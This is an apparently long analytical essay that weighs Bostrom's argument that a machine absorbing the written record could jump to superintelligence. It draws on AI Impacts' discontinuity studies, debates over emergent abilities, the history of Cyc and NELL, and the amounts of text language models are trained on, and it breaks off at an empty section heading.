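# Whether a machine that absorbed the whole written record at once would make a sudden jump in capability

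## The argument that a fast reader would become superintelligent

The written record, all the text people have produced and kept, is far too large for anyone to read, and even a specialist reads only a small part of the literature in one field. A machine that read with understanding at the speed of a computer could in principle read most of it, and some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that such a machine would leap past human ability within weeks. The version of the argument that later critics addressed comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might come to exceed people in general intelligence. The argument takes up about a page of a chapter on how fast that could happen.

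Bostrom starts from two programs of the time. TextRunner, a University of Washington research project, pulled simple facts out of 500 million web pages. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Both could extract information from text and draw simple inferences, though neither understood it as a person does. He then imagines a distant descendant of such a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old and at something like TextRunner's speed. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers much more, but it knows far less, and he supposes that these differences might roughly cancel, making the machine about as good as a person at solving problems in general. It then starts reading, and "within a few weeks" it has mastered the contents of the Library of Congress. It now knows more than any human being, still thinks vastly faster, and has become at least "weakly superintelligent".

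The figure of 500 million pages is the size of TextRunner's collection. Bostrom gives no reading speed, but a person who read a page a minute, day and night, would need about 950 years to finish that many pages. A machine would have to read about 275 pages a second to finish them in three weeks.

Bostrom calls the machine in his story only "weakly" superintelligent. He keeps the term "strong superintelligence" for a machine far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. The machine in the story has not reached that level, but it has begun the climb that he calls the takeoff. He also passes quickly over a gap in the story. A reader with a ten-year-old's comprehension could not understand a graduate text on enzymes at any speed. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the machine's comprehension improving as it reads, with the easier books preparing it for the harder ones.

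### Why reading might be the cheap way up

Bostrom fits the story into a general relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If the same team works equally hard on two systems and one improves ten times as fast, that system has a tenth of the recalcitrance. Bostrom calls the relation between these two quantities and the rate of improvement "merely qualitative", since none of the three has agreed units. Under this relation, the only way to find a system's recalcitrance is to watch how fast the system improves under a known effort, so the relation alone gives no reason to expect a jump. A claim that recalcitrance will be low needs separate support, and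 Bostrom looks for it in a machine's algorithms, content and hardware, the three things about it that people can improve.

He is unsure how hard it would be to improve algorithms, the core methods by which a system processes information. It could be very easy if a single missing insight had blocked progress, or if a general reasoning component had been improving unnoticed while specialised components still gave better answers. It could also be very hard. Hardware looks easier, because twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, though much depends on how much hardware a project starts with. In his example, a million dollars could expand a program that runs on one personal computer by a factor of thousands, while a program that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand.

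Bostrom uses "content" to mean what a system knows, such as stored observations, libraries of specialised skills and inventories of facts. For a machine that can read, much of this already exists in other people's writing and is free or nearly free. Algorithms that are hard to improve therefore need not slow the machine down, because the relation depends on the recalcitrance of the whole system, and effort can go wherever it produces the most improvement. If reading yields a given improvement for a fiftieth of the effort that better algorithms would take, the same people working just as hard would make progress fifty times as fast for as long as worthwhile material remained. Bostrom uses the term "content overhang" for existing text that a system could benefit from but has not yet absorbed.

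His argument that recalcitrance will be low in this way depends on the machine reaching human level without having had access to the material, or without having been able to digest it. The second alternative is looser than the first, because a system that had read all the text but understood little of it would still have an overhang, and could still gain by rereading it once it had become a better reader.

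The language models behind present-day chatbots do not fit this argument well. They acquire most of what they know in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word) in a very large collection of text. They develop the ability to make sense of a paragraph in the same process, and from the same text, as the knowledge that paragraphs contain. These models also do not divide neatly into algorithms and content. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold both what a model has retained from its reading and much of how it handles a new question. Bostrom expected the line between algorithms and content to blur, and he offered the distinction only as a rough way of pointing to one source of gains.

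### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. The record holds far more usable knowledge than any one mind has combined. Bostrom measures from a "human baseline", a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, so the person whom the machine has to overtake can already look things up. The machine must gain from having the whole collection together at once, for instance by noticing that a result in one journal answers a question in another. If specialists have already drawn most of the value out of the record, a machine that reads all of it becomes an expert in every field and gets no further than the experts in any of them. No person manages that much, but it is a good deal less than the argument promises.

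2. A machine can read with understanding before it has taken in the record. If understanding comes only from reading a large share of the record, the machine collects the gain bit by bit while it is still learning to read, and little remains for afterwards. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, made this objection; Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had bet the other way, on entering enough knowledge by hand that the program could one day read for itself.

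3. Once it can read, it reads quickly. TextRunner did comparatively little with each page. A system that follows an argument, checks it against what it already knows and goes back over the hard parts may need far more computing per page, and with enough of that the weeks turn into years. Copies of the program could divide the library among themselves and then pool what each had learned, an advantage of software that Bostrom describes elsewhere in the book, though he adds that the copies would need a common format for storing it. If reading with understanding stays slow, the machine ends up just as learned, and its rise looks like ordinary progress.

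4. What it reads becomes usable ability. Memory is the easy part. Bostrom remarks that there is little point in reading a library if the reader forgets the early entries before reaching the later ones, and he expects an AI to have room enough. But a system can keep a fact and still fail to use it on a problem where it would help, and some skills may never come from text at all. One commenter in Grace's reading group objected that real learning comes from practice and setbacks. If that is right, a machine that has only read becomes an excellent reference work.

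5. The gain comes in many fields at once and is large against the trend. A machine whose reading transforms its chemistry and leaves its engineering and its grasp of strategy where they were is a very good chemist, and Bostrom's claim is about general problem-solving. Size is relative as well: if machines were improving fast anyway, the same gain might amount to a few months of expected progress, and measuring a jump takes some care.

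The argument fails in different ways depending on which premise is false. If the machine reads slowly, or learns to read only by reading, it may still gain all the knowledge, but its improvement would be spread out over time. If the record holds little that people have not already used, or if the machine cannot use that material, no reading speed will help.

### A gain that happens once

The reading argument is easy to confuse with the better-known argument about recursive self-improvement, in which a machine improves its own design, becomes better at design as a result, and so makes the next gain faster. Reading gives a one-time gain, because the written record is finite and people add little to it in a month compared with what has accumulated over centuries. Once a machine has read everything worth reading, it improves at whatever pace its algorithms and hardware allow. Grace calls overhangs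 of content and hardware "one-off events" for this reason. In her reconstruction, the chapter's case for a fast takeoff has ten steps, and content bears on only one of them, the claim that recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when machines reach human level.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces self-improvement with an example from nuclear history that also happens to show how it differs from reading. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new, higher level. After the last pull, it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes, because k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron gave rise to, had passed one and reached 1.0006. Reading a library resembles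 one of the earlier pulls, in that capability would rise, possibly by a lot, and then level off.

Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the returns when an intelligence invests its work in becoming more intelligent, and he warns that he is not arguing from the analogy. If k is below one, the effort fizzles out; if it is slightly above one, growth resembles that of the world economy; and if it is well above one, growth is explosive. The effort would fizzle out if every equal step in performance took exponentially more computing, because work w would then return only about log(w), and reinvesting the proceeds would add less and less.

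Bostrom makes the same argument with his own relation. Optimization power is the sum of what the system, its developers and the rest of the world contribute to the system's improvement. The system's share is tiny early on, and the crossover is his term for the point at which it exceeds the other two combined. Purely as an illustration, he considers a case in which steady outside effort doubles a machine's capability every 18 months and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. If I is capability and c is the outside effort, capability grows at a rate of cI before the machine helps and (c + I)I once it puts its full ability into the work. From the crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover and becomes infinite in the equation at 18 months, which Bostrom takes as a sign that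 physical limits would by then have broken the equation's assumptions.

That calculation does not include reading, but a one-off gain from reading can still start the process it describes, because a machine that has read the literature on computer science and chip design may contribute more to its own improvement than it did before. The increase needed depends on how much the machine already contributed. If it supplied a tenth of the useful effort that everyone else did, reading would have to multiply its contribution more than tenfold to bring it to the crossover, while a machine already close to that point would need only a small increase. Even extensive knowledge of most other subjects would do little to help the machine improve itself.

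Whether growth would then sustain itself is a separate dispute. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a series of 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson observes in his opening posts that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly. He adds that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a machine could gain a lot of capability from reading without that gain leading to further growth.

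### Earlier versions

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The argument depends on the machine's ability to design other machines. The paper also discusses meaning, recall and information retrieval, and its abstract connects these topics with what people would need to understand about the brain to build such a machine.

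A 2008 passage by Yudkowsky, which Bostrom quotes, describes a leap from below human level to far above it in a month or so, close to the time that the reader spends in the library. Yudkowsky attributes the leap to how people judge intelligence. They picture a dull person and Einstein at opposite ends of a scale, but the two would be nearly together on a scale of all possible minds. An AI that improved at a steady pace would therefore seem stupid for a long time and then suddenly seem brilliant.

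The futurist Ray Kurzweil came closer to the reading argument. The blurb of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts that computers will have "read all the world's literature" by about 2030. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he said that machines would "go out on the web and master all of civilization's science and engineering". He immediately added that they would read and improve their own source code in an accelerating cycle. Kurzweil thus treats reading and self-improvement as parts of one process. Bostrom separates them and makes the more specific claim that reading alone could start a takeoff, even for a machine whose algorithms are hard to improve.

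## What counts as a discontinuous jump

A gain in ability counts as a jump only relative to how much machines would have improved anyway. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by a group that researches how AI might develop, measures a jump by how many years earlier a result came than the previous trend implied. The researchers divide the gain by the old yearly rate and subtract the years that passed. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They call a discontinuity of more than 10 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

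AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that, because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes up all the missed progress in a day has no discontinuity.

Whether a score counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. If AI systems scored 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a test in successive years, a score of 70 the next year would be two years early. If the earlier scores had instead doubled each year, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, the trend would have pointed to 80, and the same 30-point gain would be about two months late. With little data, it can be impossible to tell which trend is right. Scores of 20 and 40 in successive years, for example, fit a straight line and a doubling equally well.

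AI Impacts leans towards an exponential trend in doubtful cases, and the choice of trend can greatly change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which Grace uses as a proxy for ship size in general, had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

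### Four shapes of progress

The invented scores below tell a discontinuity apart from three other patterns that people may also describe as a leap.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 170 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
| Lasting rise in the growth rate | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| Fast but continuous climb | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
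| One-off gain over three years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 140 | 190 | 200 |

In the discontinuous case, the score rises by 130 points in year 5 instead of the expected 10. That is 13 years' progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 12 years. The lasting rise in the growth rate puts the score only two years ahead of the old trend in year 5, but the lead keeps widening and would match that of the discontinuous case in year 10. The continuous climb ends far above the other cases without a jump, because the score doubled every year from the start. The one-off gain reaches the same level as the discontinuous case and then returns to 10 points a year, but no single year brings more than five years' progress.

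A gain is discontinuous if it arrives suddenly and one-off if progress then returns to its old rate, so the same gain can be both. Bostrom's story of the machine in the library implies a gain that is both. If the machine reads slowly, its progress looks more like the last row of the table.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, warns that many quantities grow rapidly for a time and then level off. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, reached infinity in 2026, while the projections he cites level off at around 11 billion people by 2100. Thorstad is arguing against claims about recursive self-improvement, but the same caution applies to extrapolating from the weeks in which a machine is absorbing the written record.

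Bostrom's story does not specify how many years of progress the jump represents. If machines would otherwise have needed thirty years to get from an ordinary person's ability to weak superintelligence, the machine that reads everything gets there about thirty years early. If they would have needed two, the jump is too small for AI Impacts to count, though it might still greatly shock anyone living through it.

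### Takeoff speeds

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The few weeks in the library fall between fast and moderate, and they cover only the start of the rise in capability. These categories don't depend on the earlier trend. An ability that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two months takes twenty months. Bostrom would call the first slow and the second moderate, though both could stay on trend throughout.

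Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic definition in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and likewise if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. This definition compares growth with earlier growth, so it is closer to AI Impacts' approach than Bostrom's durations are. Kokotajlo looked through estimates of past world output for doublings that came with less warning than Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The earlier one is less certain because the data are sparse.

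The word "slow" can be misleading, because this definition includes some fast takeoffs. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of an economy in which AI can replace human workers completely and AI output triples every year. The first year in which total output doubles is the one in which AI output grows from equal to human output to three times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. With a little ordinary growth, the economy doubles over those four years, before the one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff counts as slow.

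A machine could therefore make a large jump in ability by reading, even if world output followed Christiano's slow path. This could happen if businesses took years to put the machine to use, or if weaker readers had already sped up the economy. Christiano expects something like the latter for AI in general, arguing that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and would have almost as big an effect. For reading, this would mean that mediocre machines come first and produce much of the value that is easy to get from the written record. However, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a later debate, reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

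### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and Google Images searches for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and the price of books.

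The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these came from trends so noisy or sparse that a departure from the best guess was not very surprising. They judged only 20 to be clear, or "robust", breaks. Ten events produced the robust discontinuities of more than a century, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one.

AI Impacts went looking for jumps and describes that 32% as a loose upper bound for similar trends, so it is not the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. The search may have missed some jumps in trends that it followed for only short periods. Large robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points in the average trend but 14% of total progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

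Nuclear weapons are the most familiar case. According to Grace, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether even nuclear weapons count as a discontinuous jump depends on the measure.

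The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better model for the reading argument. It was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, and AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military payload across the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this had no effect on the Atlantic record until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles without landing. Reading may have a similar threshold, with a machine getting little from a text until its comprehension is good enough, and a great deal after that. Computers could process pages quickly long before they could understand them, so if understanding arrived suddenly, they would suddenly be able to learn from text at that speed.

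Printing is the closest historical case to the written record, but a less dramatic one. AI Impacts measured a discontinuity in the number of books produced around the time the press appeared, but it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart. Growth changed more clearly, with the doubling time for book production falling from 104 years to 43. A table in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* nevertheless rates Gutenberg's press as a big discontinuity. Both can be right, since a technology can transform a society over a century without a sudden break in the number of books.

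In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump often marks the start of faster progress. The reading argument by itself implies instead that progress would return to its old rate, and there are precedents for that too. Egypt's builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres over about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

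The study covered only two trends in AI. The best chess program's rating showed no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was not a discontinuity of that size either, although there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

### Arguments for a jump near advanced AI

A low base rate would matter less if there were a specific reason to expect AI to be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven proposed reasons and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The article's discussion of the base rate predates the 2020 count. None of the eleven reasons concerns existing text, but two are relevant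 to reading.

According to the argument from uneven skills, a machine must reach an adequate level in every skill a job needs before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some of them. Bostrom's reader fits this description closely, since it has superhuman speed and memory and lacks only comprehension. AI Impacts replies that people rarely have to wait for a complete replacement, because they can combine a machine's strengths with their own. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, and scholars had search engines long before any machine could understand an article. This reply is weaker for reading than for navigation, because a search engine gives a scholar only quick retrieval. Someone still has to understand the articles at human speed, so most of the machine's advantage stays unused until it can understand them itself.

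According to the argument from payoff thresholds, steady technical progress can suddenly change a technology's value, as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers that people who can see a large reward ahead will spend heavily to reach it early, and the expense will cancel much of the gain. This reply holds only if developers know roughly where the threshold is, because few people would pay in advance for a level of comprehension whose value nobody had recognised.

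### How a test can create or hide a jump

A test score can jump while the ability behind it improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps and is marked correct only if every step is right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, a system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the score from about 0.001 to 0.03, which still looks like zero on most graphs. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 moves the score from about 0.11 to 0.60.

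This can distort a discontinuity measured in years. Suppose p has gone from 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.80 in successive years and the next release reaches 0.95. That jump is three years' progress if measured by single steps, but more than twelve if measured by whole tasks against a straight-line trend. Using an exponential trend for the whole-task score gives about two and a half years.

Researchers had a long dispute over whether apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from the way the models were scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*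 (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from harsh scoring and disappeared under measures that gave credit for partial progress. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes how Schaeffer also applied harsh scoring to a vision model and produced an apparent jump where nobody had reported one.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a real case similar to the ten-step task. It tested nineteen models on a set of reasoning problems. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. A trend the researchers fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. In one group of problems the last step was a simple division, so the researchers suspected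 that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

Scoring does not explain every apparent jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous measures, including the probability a model gave the right answer, and still found that performance began to improve only once a model's prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level. But such a threshold is compatible with slow progress, because developers may take years to reach it.

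More recent work has looked at single skills in small models. In one part of *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved versions of existing models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved version and the next. The rise came at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Copying the later patterns into the version just before the rise produced most of the improvement.

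Chance affects when a skill appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained in the same way from different random starting points could learn a skill or fail to, and that the odds of success changed gradually as models grew. A graph with one model at each size can therefore show a sudden jump even when the odds have risen smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

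A test can also fail to show a jump. A system that already scores 98 out of 100 can gain only two more points, however much it improves, and if one skill among a hundred goes from 0 to 100, the average rises by only one point. Abrupt gains in separate skills at different times can therefore produce a smooth rise in the average. Bostrom's argument depends on many skills improving together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing at the same point in training, but they tracked features such as word length and vocabulary, which are weak evidence of whether a model's chemistry and engineering skills would improve together.

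## Whether reading with understanding arrives all at once

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace asks how a development project could produce Bostrom's machine, which reads well but has read almost nothing. Programs learn to read in stages, and developers can give them text at every stage. By the time a program reads as well as a person, it should already have processed most of the internet. She expects that before machines reach human-level intelligence, developers will also have used any other easy source of improvement that doesn't require it.

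Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) extends the objection to successively weaker readers. If a ten-year-old's comprehension is enough to profit from the internet, a machine that read like a six-year-old should already have consumed it. Before that, a cruder program could have worked through a version of the web simplified for machines. This sequence goes back to TextRunner, which was already in use before Bostrom's book came out. Tomasik also expects a company to turn a slightly better reader into a large-scale product as soon as the improvement might win it customers.

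The regress works only if comprehension comes in degrees and the lower degrees are useful. To support the first condition, Tomasik cites Bostrom's remark that reading like a ten-year-old is probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI. If so, a single improvement that produced this kind of reading would also have to produce general intelligence, and Tomasik sees little precedent for that. Even neural networks developed in stages, and he guesses that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning cut error rates by about half. On the second condition, he thinks human workers and narrow programs can supply whatever an unfinished system lacks, so it can be useful early.

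### How a threshold could still exist

Two replies draw on cases Bostrom raised in discussing algorithms: a single missing insight, and a general component that improves unnoticed. A commenter in Grace's reading group applied the first to reading, suggesting that perhaps no machine below human level can read at all, because the right algorithm is so unlike existing ones that it fails completely until it works. The commenter then pointed out that this "pushes back the rhetorical buck", since the unread library was supposed to explain the jump in capability, and now the jump in comprehension needs its own explanation. The library would still matter, because it would turn a sudden gain in comprehension into a much larger gain in knowledge.

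The other reply concerns a program that uses whichever of two components does better. Suppose a specialised fact extractor scores 50 and gains one point a year, while a general reader scores 10 and doubles every year. The program scores 50, 51 and 52 in the first three years and 80 in the fourth. Anyone who watched only the program's score would have thought progress was slow. But that score is always the larger of two smoothly growing numbers, so when the general reader overtakes the extractor, it starts to climb faster rather than leaping. A related complaint in the group was that two of Bostrom's three arguments about algorithms show only how easy progress might be mistaken for hard progress, not that progress would be easy. Tomasik adds that the developers, at least, would be watching the performance figures closely.

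This second reply is stronger for reading than in general. As long as the extractor gives better answers, the developers may see no point in running the general reader over the whole web, so it could overtake the extractor before it has read the web. However, if a program becomes a better reader by reading, they have a reason to feed it text long before it outperforms other systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was far worse than specialised systems at translation and summarising, but OpenAI still trained a larger successor on more text.

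A machine's understanding of a library can grow gradually even if it either understands a given page or doesn't. Pages differ in difficulty, so a small improvement in the machine lets it understand some more of them, and the total rises gradually. The exception would be a cascade, in which the machine learns enough from each page it understands to understand more than one further page. A machine just below that threshold would soon run out of pages it could follow, while one just above it could go on to read everything. I think this mechanism fits Bostrom's story best, because his machine's comprehension has to improve as it reads.

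The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent a decade on programs that made their own discoveries, then built a forty-year project on a similar idea.

### Cyc and the crossover that did not come

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that people learn at the fringe of what they already know, so a program that knows very little can learn only slowly. He thought researchers could either build a machine with an infant's instincts and a suitable body, then raise it for years and send it to kindergarten, or write down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows. Lenat took the second approach with the Cyc project, which he started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

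*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) explains why Cyc's developers did not simply have the program read. Someone who understands that Abraham Lincoln was assassinated also understands that he was alive beforehand and was no longer president two months later, but textbooks don't mention that people who die stay dead. A program also needs common sense to work out who "they" are when police arrest protestors because "they feared violence", and who "they" are if the reason is instead that "they advocated violence". The developers concluded that a machine could not get common sense by reading, because reading requires it, so people would have to enter it by hand.

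By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point he expected a "crossover" (unrelated to Bostrom's use of the word), after which it would be more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. His joking answer to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994". He had some reason for optimism, because each new fact was taking less work to enter as the basic vocabulary settled.

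In *CYC-O*, a 1994 WIRED interview, the interviewer noted that the number of rules thought sufficient had risen from one million to two million and then four million. Lenat replied that 20 to 40 million more things had to go in over the next decade. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about a million handwritten axioms after a person-century of work and described the project as "moving toward the transition point", although the predicted date for reaching that point had passed. Lenat did not think the exact count mattered, since one general rule about professions can replace a million specific ones.

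Cyc eventually learned a little from text. In *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System*, Curtis, Baxter and colleagues describe a prototype built on Cyc when it held more than five million assertions. While processing the Wikipedia article on Angola, the prototype met the unfamiliar phrase "Bantu word". Cyc already contained the rule that every word belongs to some language, and the prototype used it to propose a new rule that the name of a language followed by a kind of word means a word of that kind in that language. This is learning at the fringe, much as Lenat had described it. But it depended on a great deal of hand-built machinery, and the program sent some of its new rules to trained staff for review.

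Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the effort behind Cyc at 2,000 person-years and the result at tens of millions of assertions. Software tools had sped up the work, but people still checked every axiom by hand before it went in. Liu, in *Cyc*, calls the project a failure that cost 200 million dollars and left no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who credits Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to significant portions of common sense. Forbus is praising how Cyc represents knowledge, which doesn't show whether it could gather knowledge by reading.

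Cyc's history can't rule out a threshold, because the project may have stopped short of it. But it counts against the order of events in Bostrom's story, in which a machine first gains understanding and then reads the library. Cyc was the most serious attempt to follow that order, and after four decades people were still supplying the understanding.

The developers were also wrong that a machine could not get common sense from text. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a test made of pronoun puzzles like the one about the police. By 2019, language models trained on large collections of text and then on such puzzles answered more than 90% of them correctly. Writers seldom state that the dead stay dead, but what they write about the dead is consistent with it, and a program that learns to predict enough of their sentences can pick up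 the pattern.

### Programs that read before they understood

The crude early readers in Tomasik's regress did exist. Besides TextRunner, there was the Never-Ending Language Learning system (NELL), which began reading the web around the clock in January 2010. According to the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), it had collected 120 million beliefs, each with a level of confidence attached. That is nearly 40,000 a day, more than any team of people writing axioms could match. The paper also says that NELL's shallow representation of meaning led to ambiguities and inconsistencies, and that such systems generally could not reason beyond looking up simple answers.

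NELL supports Grace's objection, since its developers set it to read before it could understand text well. But it missed most of the meaning of the vast amount of text it went through, so a better reader could have gone back over the same pages and learned far more. Bostrom's argument allows for text that has been read but poorly understood. The regress therefore also depends on comprehension improving gradually enough for the gains from rereading to arrive gradually too. Language models provide the best evidence on whether it does.

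### How much text models have read

The table compares the number of training tokens developers reported for several models with two fixed amounts. One is the Library of Congress's catalogued books, about 25 million of them, which would come to about 2.5 trillion tokens, assuming 100,000 tokens a book. The other is the stock of public text written by people, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

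| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Compared with the Library's books | Compared with the stock of public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 | 0.12 times | 0.1% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 0.56 times | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 | 0.8 times | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 6 times | 5% |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 14 times | 12% |

These comparisons measure only quantity. The models were trained mostly on web pages, and many of the Library's books have never been online. The counts include passages repeated during training, and other models generated part of Qwen3's training text. OpenAI stopped publishing token counts with GPT-4 in 2023, so the table leaves out some of the strongest models.

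From GPT-3 to Qwen3, training text grew 120-fold in just under five years, or about 2.6 times a year. Plenty of text was available in 2020, but training on it was expensive. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so training GPT-3 on as much text as Llama 3 would have taken about fifty times as much computing. Bostrom describes existing content as free or nearly free, which is true of obtaining it, but absorbing it takes hardware. Tomasik predicted in 2014 that hardware, which generally grows steadily, would limit gains from data.

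### The few weeks in the library

Bostrom's guess about reading speed was good. The largest of Meta's first Llama models took about 21 days to train on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to the company's February 2023 report. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 graphics processors. At that rate, a model would read the equivalent of the Library's books in a little over nine days. Assuming 500 tokens a page, it would read about 6,000 pages a second, more than twenty times the speed Bostrom's machine would need.

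A model in training doesn't spend extra time on a hard page, however, and the worry about speed was that careful reading might take much longer. A rough calculation suggests that the added time need not be prohibitive. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as only processing it. A model that wrote nine tokens of notes for every token it read would process ten in all, which takes a little over three times the computing of ordinary training. If the hardware ran equally efficiently, the nine days would become about a month. Writing usually uses hardware less efficiently, but even a tenfold loss would mean about ten months, and more processors would shorten that.

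So the machine can read fast enough, but it starts in a different state from the machine in the story. A language model begins training with random weights and can't complete a word. Two months later it can discuss enzymes, which is a leap at least as dramatic as the one in Bostrom's library. But its developers usually have an earlier model that is nearly as good, so the new model is a small improvement on what they already had.

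### What each addition of text is worth

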